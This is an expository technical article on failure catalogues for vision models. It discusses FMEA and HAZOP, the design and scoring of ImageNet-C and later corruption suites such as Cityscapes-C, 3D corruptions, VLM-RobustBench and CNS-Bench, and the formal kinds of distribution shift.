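# Corruption and distribution-shift taxonomies as failure catalogues for vision models

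## Failure lists for vision models and the question they raise

A failure catalogue is a list of the ways a system can go wrong, written so that testing the system on every entry counts as evidence of safety. For a vision model, a program that takes an image and returns a label or a set of outlined objects, the entries are mostly changes to the image: noise, blur, fog, darkness, heavy compression, or objects that fit none of the model's labels. Engineers run the model on each entry and report the scores, usually with an average. Nobody expects the list to cover everything a camera will meet, so the scores are useful largely as evidence about unlisted shifts, the changes that the list leaves out. It is not obvious that they are strong evidence.

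### Distribution shift in one street scene

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function $f$ from such grids to a fixed set of labels. Engineers fit it on pairs of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, and treat the pairs as random draws from a training distribution $D$. No one writes $D$ down, and it depends on how the pairs happened to be collected. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) tested six object detectors on street images from a platform driving around the city of Karlsruhe. For a detector trained on that dataset, $D$ is roughly the streets of Karlsruhe as that platform's cameras recorded them.

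In-distribution accuracy, written $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$, is the share of new images from the training source $D$ that a classifier $f$ labels correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that classifiers are usually judged by this measure. A distribution shift is a difference between $D$ and the source of the images the model receives in use.

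Suppose the labels are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the image shows a cyclist crossing the road at noon. At dusk, the same camera's image of the scene is grainy, because little light reaches the sensor and light arrives in discrete units. Each pixel value is a bit off, but the correct label is still "cyclist". In fog, the cyclist fades toward grey and the outline softens. The correct label is still "cyclist", though in thick enough fog the image no longer contains enough information to tell, and a human would fail too. If the fog clears and a loose horse takes the cyclist's place, the image is sharp and the camera works properly, but none of the three labels is right.

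Noise and fog are corruptions because they change the image but not the correct answer, which makes them cases of covariate shift. The horse is a semantic shift because it belongs to none of the model's classes. A program can add noise or artificial fog to any number of labelled photographs and reuse the old labels for scoring, but it can't do that with the horse.

### Why a probe's list closes sooner than a camera's

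Safety engineers were writing failure lists decades before anyone used them to test neural networks. The standard method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) set out the steps. The analyst defines the system and what counts as failure, draws block diagrams of its parts, and names the ways in which each part or interface can fail. For each failure mode, the analyst traces the effect on the part, the system and the mission, grades the worst outcome on a four-step scale from minor to catastrophic, and records how an operator would notice the failure and what design change would remove it. To guard against omissions, the analyst checks each part against seven typical conditions, such as starting too early, failing to stop, or giving degraded output; the seventh covers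 anything peculiar to the system. The 1980 standard excludes software. Lindsey's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, includes software and counts a failure mode as credible if it is a plausible risk or has a probability above 0.1 percent. Lindsey also tells engineers to keep revising the analysis as designs change and test results come in. Engineers thus settle what an FMEA covers by using a checklist and a cut-off and by revising the analysis, without proving that it is complete.

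That is good enough for some devices, such as an aircraft's airspeed indicator. A pitot tube facing the oncoming air picks up its total pressure, static ports on the fuselage pick up the ambient pressure, and the indicator shows the difference. According to the FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's handbook for pilots, errors "almost always" mean a blocked tube, a blocked static port, or both. If the tube is blocked but its drain hole is open, the reading falls to zero. If the drain hole is blocked too, the trapped pressure makes the indicator behave like an altimeter, rising in a climb and falling in a descent whatever the true speed. If a static port is blocked, the airspeed reads too low above the altitude where the blockage happened and too high below it. Ice, dirt and insects can all cause blockages, but only in a few small holes, and the result is one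 wrong number. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a study of fault detection in air-data sensors, can therefore simulate its airspeed fault as a simple drift that removes 50 to 100 percent of the reading.

Even a short list of failures doesn't help people who know only part of it. The FAA's *Unreliable Airspeed Indications* (1975) followed a serious incident and a fatal accident to which false readings may have contributed. It warned that many pilots might expect a frozen pitot tube to make the airspeed reading fall or drop to zero, when trapped pressure can make it rise.

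A camera has more parts and a far richer output. Ceccarelli and Secci ran an FMEA on a vehicle camera with five components (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor, image processor), listed 26 failures, and then searched the literature for any they had missed. Some of the entries are open-ended. Heat, salt water and electrical overload can alter the image in so many ways that the description refers the reader to all the other entries. They also lacked the data to assign credible risk ratings.

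Ceccarelli and Secci also tested fewer failures than they listed. They dropped those that yield no image or no definite effect, two that they judged very rare, and a lens-distortion fault that their images could not show. They then merged the ones that look alike, which left 15 kinds of failure in 130 configurations. Dropping those failures was reasonable, but a reader who sees "26 failure modes" and "tested" in the same abstract could easily think that all 26 were tested.

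FMEA starts from a list of parts, which a camera has and a street doesn't, so all 26 failures are faults of the camera. They don't include fog or a horse in the street, because neither involves a broken camera part.

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues tried to get around this with hazard and operability analysis, which the chemical industry uses to search for weaknesses. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) gives the steps: model the system, divide it into locations, find the parameters that describe each location, choose a set of guide words, and look for a meaning in every pairing of guide word and parameter. For instance, pairing "less" with the transparency of the air gives fog. The pairings prompt the analyst to consider things the analyst would otherwise forget, but they only cover deviations in parameters that somebody thought to include.

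The work took nine experts a year and produced over 900 entries, which Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger left open for others to extend. In *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, Murschitz (2018) put the list at about 1,500 potential weaknesses by the end of 2018. Growth of more than half in three years suggests that the list is not nearing completion, though it could also mean that old entries were split more finely. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later work built on the same checklist, still describes identifying which aspects a robustness test needs as an open challenge.

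Another difference from the probe, which probably matters more than the number of pixels, is that usually nothing has broken when a vision model mislabels the cyclist. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to its basic causes, to analyse a warning system that relies on a learned sign detector. The tree treats the detector's malfunction as insufficient performance, separate from random hardware failure. The detector can go wrong in two ways, by reporting a sign that isn't there or by missing one that is, so the list of wrong outputs looks as tidy as the pitot tube's. Listing the scenes that cause those outputs is harder, and the analysis completes that list by assuming, to keep the illustration simple, that the scene contains nothing that could pass for the sign.

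Car-safety engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that the component works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that teams often leave perception components out of rigorous evaluation because a conventional safety analysis did not rate them as critical, even though small prediction errors or biased training data can still lead to a hazard.

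### The definition, and the set inside it

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the failure list a mathematical form. Let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each one a function $c$ that takes an image and returns an altered image. The corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

The inner term is the model's accuracy under a single corruption $c$: the probability that its output still matches the original label when $c$ is applied to an image drawn from $D$. The full expression averages this accuracy over the corruptions in $C$.

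The same model can get different robustness scores depending on which corruptions are in $C$ and how much weight each gets. For example, a hypothetical model might be right 90 percent of the time under noise and 40 percent under fog. With equal weights, its robustness is 65 percent. If the weights match a deployment setting where 98 of every 100 corrupted images have noise and the other two have fog, its robustness is 89 percent. If fog is left out of $C$, it is 90 percent. If darkness is added, with 20 percent accuracy, and all three are weighted equally, it is 50 percent.

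Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but hardly anyone has those frequencies. Their own benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives its 15 corruption types equal weight. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) call a plain average the straightforward way to measure the quantity, but concede that no one can be certain how often corruptions occur outside the laboratory. They also note that researchers choose the corruptions in $C$ differently, with some using real-world corruptions, some using particularly hard ones, and some using ones that follow from a theory. The paper's best scores are 93.54 percent on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 50.86 percent on a corrupted version of the harder TinyImageNet. Both scores measure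 performance on a particular list of corruptions rather than the model's general robustness.

An average can also hide a disaster. A model that scores 90 percent on 14 corruptions and zero on the fifteenth still averages 84. Hendrycks and Dietterich are open about this choice, and contrast their measure with adversarial robustness, which takes the worst result over all small changes $\delta$ to the image within a fixed budget $b$:

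$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

That is the worst case only among small additive changes aimed at the particular classifier. Fog thick enough to affect the classifier usually changes the image by more than the size limit allows.

What counts as a shift also depends on the training data, which engineers alter on purpose. Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set, such as copies that are flipped, cropped, partly erased or repainted in the style of another picture. If the copies include fog, a good fog score no longer shows how well the model handles a corruption it wasn't trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well models handle new corruptions, as people can handle a photo filter they have never seen. They therefore discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it,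 but they allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Similarly, when Siedel and colleagues added patches of random noise to training images, they left out every type of noise that appears in the test sets. For a network, though, uniform noise may not be meaningfully different from Gaussian noise.

### Complete, or predictive?

People use failure lists to support two different claims. The first is that the list is complete, meaning it includes every failure that matters within a stated scope. The second is that a model's results on the listed failures predict its results on unlisted ones. Ceccarelli and Secci sought completeness when they searched the literature for camera faults missing from their list. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the predictive claim for ImageNet-C, writing that better scores "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and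 numerous".

A single important omission shows that a list is incomplete, but not that it predicts poorly. An election poll can forecast the result even though it omits nearly every voter. But pollsters sample at random from a known electorate, whereas researchers pick corruptions by hand, presumably favoring those that are easy to program, and have no register of all possible image changes to sample from. A "diverse and numerous" set of corruptions therefore gives a reason to hope that the list is predictive, but this needs to be tested.

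Calling a failure list complete means little until someone states its scope. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), which adapts FMEA and related methods to current AI, holds that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence. It also holds that average benchmark accuracy measures capability and does not establish reliability. The evidence expires when the model or its conditions change. One can at least argue about whether a list is complete for an envelope like "daylight, dry roads, this camera", but "images" is too broad for that.

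"Predict" can also mean several things. Let $L(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the listed shifts and $U(f)$ its accuracy on an unlisted one. The weakest useful meaning is that the list ranks models correctly, so that if $L(A)>L(B)$, then $U(A)>U(B)$. A stronger one is that an engineer can calculate $U(f)$ from $L(f)$ to within a few points, perhaps with a conversion rule fitted on other models. The strongest is that the results on the list guarantee a minimum value of $U(f)$ for every unlisted shift in a stated family.

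Suppose model A scores 80 percent on the failure list and model B scores 70, and on an unlisted shift they score 45 and 40. The ranking holds, but A's score on the list overestimates its accuracy on the new shift by 35 points. If A scored 10 and B scored 5 on another unlisted shift, the ranking would still hold, but both models would be useless.

Which meaning matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models needs only a ranking, and Hendrycks and Dietterich offer one when they describe their benchmark as showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. But a preferable classifier may still be inadequate. The fault tree in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assigns the sign detector a maximum probability of malfunction, and an engineer needs at least an error level to check whether a detector stays within that limit.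 If the limit has to hold in every condition within the envelope, the engineer needs a bound, which can't be derived from test scores alone because it requires some assumption that ties the unlisted shifts to the listed ones.

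## How corruption suites are built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019 as a public set of images for testing corruption robustness as they defined it. The images are altered versions of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes such as "toucan" and "school bus". A program applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to every photograph, which gives 75 versions of each. Later suites borrowed much of this design, including the scoring, so its quirks also appear in suites built on other datasets.

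### Fifteen corruptions in four groups

| Group | Corruptions used for testing | Kept for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (light arriving in discrete units), impulse noise (bit errors) | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (a camera moving quickly toward the object) | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice on a lens or window), fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
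| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The programs add random variation where possible, so no two photographs get the same fog pattern. The finished files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts.

Hendrycks and Dietterich picked corruptions that they considered common in natural images. They describe no procedure for finding missing corruptions, such as the guide words of *CV-HAZOP*. Their list leaves out camera tilt, lens distortion, and objects partly hidden behind others.

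The grouping also affects the score. Noise supplies three of the 15 entries and blur four, so together they make up almost half of an equally weighted average. The three kinds of noise look much alike, and a model that copes with one probably copes with the others, in which case a single improvement counts three times. (How far the entries overlap is something researchers have measured.)

The validation column lists corruptions that developers can use to tune training methods, since tuning on the 15 test corruptions would defeat the rule against training on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply one for each group. These are still fairly similar to the test corruptions. Speckle noise, for example, is random noise on each pixel, so tuning on it reveals a fair amount about the noise corruptions that make up a fifth of the test.

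### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

The scores start from the error rate, the share of images that a classifier labels wrongly. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on the unaltered photographs. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

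The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. The reference model is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, which scores 100 percent by definition. Lower scores are better.

The division is there because some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 56.5 percent of the brightened images and 92.3 percent of those with impulse noise. After division, both count as 100. Although mCE weights the corruption errors equally, it therefore gives more weight to mistakes on corruptions where AlexNet's error rate is lower. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point lowers mCE by about 0.12 on brightness and about 0.07 on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do. Any would give a usable score, but a different baseline would weight the corruptions differently, which can reverse the order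 of two models.

A model's mCE measures its error relative to AlexNet's, but is easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has an mCE of 76.7. Multiplying each of its 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption gives an average error rate of about 61 percent.

A model can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on everything. To isolate the damage that corruption does, the relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

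$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

The invented example below uses only two corruptions to show how these numbers can diverge. The error rates are percentages, averaged over the five severities.

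| | Reference | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Error under noise | 90 | 81 | 63 |
| Error under pixelation | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Corruption error, noise | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Corruption error, pixelation | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| mCE | 100 | 85 | 80 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 96 | 114 |

The new model lowers mCE from 85 to 80, so it would rank as more robust on a leaderboard. But it makes more mistakes than the old model on pixelated images, 54 percent against 48, so the old model is the better choice for cameras that send low-resolution video. The new model's relative mCE is also worse, because its clean error is much lower and its error therefore rises more under pixelation.

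VGG-19, a network from the generation after AlexNet, has an mCE of 88.9, clearly better than AlexNet's 100, but its corruption error on pixelated images is 102. Pixelation eliminates VGG-19's 16-point lead on clean photographs, where it errs 27.6 percent of the time against AlexNet's 43.5 percent.

The most quoted finding of the ImageNet-C paper comes from the relative score. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed and that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gains. The raw results support this conclusion, since corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average and ResNet-50's by about 37.

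Relative mCE shouldn't be reported alone either. A classifier that gives every image the same label has the same very high error rate with or without fog, so its relative mCE is zero, as good a score as one could reasonably expect, even though its mCE would be very high. The two numbers only make sense together, preferably with the 15 separate corruption errors.

A varied list of corruptions can reveal harm that a narrower test would miss. In one of the paper's failed experiments, Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising filter on images before passing them to ResNet-50, and mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the filter probably also removed fine detail from noise-free images, and that this slight blurring outweighed the gains on noisy ones, so a test made only of noise could have shown an improvement.

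### ImageNet-P and the stability of an answer

The same paper introduced a companion suite, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's answer stays put when the image barely changes. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time; in others it tilts, brightens or gathers snow. There are ten such perturbations. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames between which the label changes:

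$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right).$$

For noise, where the frames don't follow from one another, the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame instead of the previous one. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's for each perturbation, then averaged over the perturbations.

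This formula doesn't use the correct label, so a model that calls a toucan a pelican in every frame gets a perfect score. Even so, the results were poor. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time when only the scale changed, and did so gradually.

Models can also rank differently on the two suites. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). The rankings can differ because mCE measures accuracy and the flip rate measures stability, so "robust to noise, blur and weather" has at least two meanings even within one paper.

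### Street scenes and scene depth

Driving requires more than classifying one centred object. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the 15 corruptions to images of any size and applied them to three object-detection datasets, including Cityscapes, whose corrupted street scenes form Cityscapes-C. They kept the five severities, the four validation corruptions and the rule against training on the 15. They also wrote that testing every possible corruption is impossible, and offered their 15 as a useful approximation.

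They changed the scoring. A detector's performance $P$ is its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. The mean performance under corruption is a plain average over the 15 corruptions and five severities, with no reference model:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

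The second quantity, rPC, is the fraction of its clean performance that a model keeps on corrupted images. Faster R-CNN, a common detector, kept 60 percent on a dataset of fairly simple pictures, 50 percent on a harder one, and 33 percent on Cityscapes-C, where many objects are small. The detector's design and the corruptions were the same each time, so the score also depends on the photographs.

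Dividing the corrupted score by the clean score can lead to a different conclusion from subtracting one from the other. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger backbone network, its clean score on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. The difference stayed at about 18 points, but the corrupted score rose from 50 to 57 percent of the clean score. Papers that report "relative robustness" may mean either measure.

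Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, built another Cityscapes-C for models that label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. They thought some of the ImageNet-C corruptions were too crude to represent a real camera, and added three of their own. The first is sensor noise that is stronger in dark regions. The second is lens blur that grows toward the edge of the frame, which they computed with optical design software for a typical front-facing car camera. The third is the barrel distortion of a wide lens, which they also had to apply to the ground-truth labels because it moves the objects.

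The camera-like versions did far less damage. The strongest variant of their main model scored 78.6 on clean images (percent overlap between predicted and true regions), 76.4 under the computed lens blur and 60.9 under defocus blur. It scored 50.2 under the intensity-dependent noise and 14.9 under plain Gaussian noise. ImageNet-C may exaggerate the damage, but nobody had matched the strengths of the two noises, so the gap between their scores may come from the settings as much as from the realism.

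ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat sheet. Its motion blur smears a nearby cyclist and a distant church by the same amount, which no moving camera does. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point or a full 3D model of the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

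$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)},$$

where $R(x)$ is the clean pixel, $A$ the colour of the fog, $d(x)$ the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. With $\beta=0.02$ per metre, a cyclist 10 metres away keeps 82 percent of the original signal and a car at 100 metres keeps 14 percent. For motion blur, the program turns the image into a cloud of points, renders it from several positions along a camera path, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and blends the views. Other entries hide one object behind another or roll the camera.

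Ordinary photographs don't record how far away objects are. Kar and colleagues estimated these distances with a separate neural network so they could apply some of the corruptions to ImageNet. On a dataset with known distances, a model's errors on images corrupted using estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using true depth, so estimated depth is a reasonably good substitute.

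Classifiers ranked in broadly the same order on the 3D version of ImageNet-C as on the flat one, with exceptions. ANT, a training method that uses deliberately difficult noise, beats another method, AugMix, on the flat corruptions, but the two are about level on the 3D ones. Training a model that estimates scene geometry on the flat corruptions cut its error by about 10 percent on those corruptions, but by only about 3 percent on the 3D ones. Kar and colleagues state that their 3D set is "not exhaustive" and that they did not balance the types within it.

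Among later datasets, ImageNet-C-bar collects corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, LAION-C uses distortions intended to be rare on the web, and ACDC consists of street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

### A suite for models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) includes 49 kinds of image alteration for testing these models. Of these, 42 come in low, medium and high severity, and seven are on-off transforms such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The additions to the ImageNet-C families include rotation, blocked-out regions, watermarks, overlaid text, and enlarging or shrinking the image.

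They tested 11 open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, but no leading closed systems, and based the main comparison on nine. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which depend more on reasoning and subject knowledge.

On MMBench, between 64 and 90 percent of low-severity settings, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. A few settings did nearly all the harm. Enlarging the image by interpolation at the highest setting lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and strong elastic distortion lowered it by 23 to 29. Heavy JPEG compression, which looks awful to a person, lowered the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by well under one point. Saxena and colleagues describe the models as strong on meaning but spatially fragile. They suspect this is because the models cut an image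 into small patches, so shifting or warping a patch's contents does more harm than changing its colour. They didn't test this directly.

Flipping the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Part of this loss may come from the answer key rather than the models. A corruption is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, as a flip does when the task is to recognise a toucan. But if the question is which object is on the left, mirroring the image changes the correct answer, and if the question is what colour the car is, inverting the colours does, while the answer key stays the same. Scores fell most overall on MMBench's image style questions, and a heavily altered photograph arguably has a different style.

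Saxena and colleagues also ran every question without its image. This check matters because corrupting an image can't lower the score of a model that ignores it. Including the image raised scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. On average, one small Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones, which reflects the questions more than the model's vision.

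They also report an mCE, using the ImageNet-C formula but with a different reference model, the one with the lowest clean accuracy on each question set. The best mCE on MMBench is 62.9. This can't be compared with the 62.2 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for a large classifier in 2019, because the reference model, the list of corruptions and the task are different.

### What a severity number means

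In all of these suites, severity is an index into a table of program settings. For Saxena and colleagues, low, medium and high mean JPEG quality 80, 50 and 20, rotation by 5, 15 and 30 degrees, or enlargement by factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. Whoever writes the table decides what counts as severe. The levels only rank settings within one program and share no common unit across programs, so severity 3 fog is not necessarily as severe as severity 3 blur.

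Severity levels also do not carry over from one dataset to another. When Kamann and Rother applied the ImageNet-C noise settings to street scenes, the effect was so drastic that they averaged only the first three of the five levels. The noise and blur scores in the same table are therefore averages over different severity ranges.

Kar and colleagues tried to put severities on a common scale. Where a 3D corruption had a 2D counterpart in ImageNet-C, they adjusted its strength until the corrupted images were, on average, as similar to the originals as the ImageNet-C versions at the same severity. They compared images using SSIM, a standard measure of how closely two images match in structure. This makes the two suites easier to compare, but images with equal SSIM scores may not be equally hard for a model. It also replaces fog thickness, $\beta$, which an engineer can measure on a road, with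 a severity level that has no physical unit.

Even within one corruption, higher severity sometimes does less damage. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points on MMBench under low-severity glass blur, 5.6 under medium and 4.1 under high, and the InternVL models showed the same pattern. This is better evidence of a problem than the comparison Saxena and colleagues lead with, in which mild glass blur does more damage than strong changes of other kinds. Differences between the "low" setting of one corruption program and the "high" setting of another mostly reflect how someone chose those settings.

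Saxena and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrank at some step up in severity for 30 percent of the pairings of model and corruption on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro. These rates probably overstate the problem. If a corruption has no real effect, its losses at the three severity levels differ only by chance, and three random numbers are out of rising order five times in six. Many settings on MMMU-Pro had little or no effect, and one percentage point of accuracy there is only about five questions. The results still depend on which 532 questions happened to be drawn, although Saxena and colleagues argue that fixed random seeds rule out chance.

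### Rankings that change with strength

Averaging over severities would do little harm if the better model were better at every strength. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, checked this for more than 40 classifiers. Instead of editing photographs, they generated images with Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from text. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 shifts, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. Six of the shifts are weather, such as heavy snow or a sandstorm, and eight are styles, such as a painting or a tattoo. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's original weights and $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ for the adjustments, then

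$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\cdot\theta_{\text{shift}},$$

and turning up $s$ adds snow gradually to what is recognisably the same picture. They used six strengths from 0 to 2.5, with about 32,000 images at each.

A generator pushed this way sometimes leaves the object out altogether, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for failing to recognize an object that isn't in the image. Dünkel and colleagues filtered out such images automatically, but in a check with human viewers, about 1 percent of the remaining images still didn't show their class.

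The ranking of the main architectures was the same at every strength of the cartoon style, but it changed with the strength of the painting style. A standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) lost less accuracy than its rivals when the painting effect was weak and more when it was strong.

The way models fail differs between shifts as well. Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point of an image as the smallest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong:

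$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s : f(X(s))\neq c\},$$

where $X(s)$ is the image at strength $s$ and $c$ its true class. Under snow, failures accumulate gradually. Under the cartoon style, many arrive together at a strength of 1.5, possibly because ImageNet has a class called "comic book" and the classifiers start choosing it. An average over strengths can't distinguish a slow decline from a cliff, and someone who has to decide when a system should stop trusting its camera would very much like to know which one to expect.

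Even averages over all 14 shifts can hide changes in which model is more accurate. ConvNeXt-Base and DINOv2-Base, two classifiers with different architectures and training, both have a mean accuracy of 89 percent. ConvNeXt is more accurate with no shift, at 93 percent to DINOv2's 91, but less accurate at the greatest shift strength, at 79 percent to 82.

Generated images have their own biases, and Dünkel and colleagues concede that a failure may not always come from the intended shift. They therefore repeated the test with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, a simple deterministic program, at seven strengths instead of five, and the rankings changed there too. They advise reporting accuracy at each strength rather than a single average. This is clearly right for a user who knows the conditions, because a camera used only in light haze needs the model that is best in light haze, regardless of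 how that model performs at severity 5.

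## Categories of shift and taxonomies of operating conditions

A corruption suite such as ImageNet-C lists individual programs for altering images, and it can't be complete because someone can always write another. Some researchers instead list classes of change, chosen so that any change falls into at least one. Safety engineers similarly describe the conditions a camera may face by listing attributes such as rainfall, lighting and road type, with a range for each. These lists can be complete, but they are less detailed, because a single entry such as "covariate shift" or "moderate rain" covers an enormous number of different images.

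### Four kinds of shift

Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that the training source yields image $x$ with label $y$, and let $Q(x,y)$ be the same probability for the images a model receives in use. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, there are two equivalent ways to write such a distribution as a product:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ can be written as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x\mid y)$. $P(x)$ describes how often each image occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each label for a given image. $P(y)$ describes how common each class is, and $P(x\mid y)$ describes what images of that class look like. Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, label shift changes $P(y)$, and concept shift changes $P(y\mid x)$, in each case with the other factor in the product held fixed. Semantic shift adds classes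 that are not in the model's label set.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Street example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | More of the images come from dusk |
| Label | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | More cyclists, who look as they did before |
| Concept | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the simplest case | The city decides that scooter riders count as cyclists |
| Semantic | The set of possible labels | The known classes | A loose horse |

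Label shift can change the best prediction for a given image, even though each class looks the same as before. Suppose 10 percent of the people in the training images are cyclists and the rest are pedestrians. At a distance, 30 percent of the cyclists and 20 percent of the pedestrians appear as the same blurred upright shape. The chance that the shape is a cyclist is $0.03/(0.03+0.18)$, or 14 percent, so a good model predicts "pedestrian". In a city where 60 percent are cyclists, the chance is $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 69 percent, and the same prediction is usually wrong.

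The blur matters in this example because it makes some labels uncertain. If every label were certain given its image, $P(y\mid x)$ would always be 0 or 1, and adding cyclists would not change it. The increase in cyclists would then be both label shift and covariate shift, so even the formal categories overlap.

Any test that alters images can miss concept shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme two-class case in which the new rule swaps the probabilities, $Q(y\mid x)=1-P(y\mid x)$. The images look the same as before, but a model that was right 90 percent of the time is now right 10 percent of the time. The same work lists sub-population shift, in which the source is a mixture of groups and only the proportions change. For example, if a model trained on both day and night images is right 90 percent of the time by day and 50 percent by night,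 its accuracy is 88 percent when 5 percent of the images are taken at night, and 70 percent when half are.

Real changes often mix these kinds. Winter brings more fog and fewer cyclists. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised pure covariate shift and pure label shift as too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a form that includes both:

$$\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}=u(x)\,v(y).$$

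This is covariate shift if $v$ is constant and label shift if $u$ is constant. It is still an assumption about how the world changes, and an engineer can't fully check it without labelled images from the new conditions.

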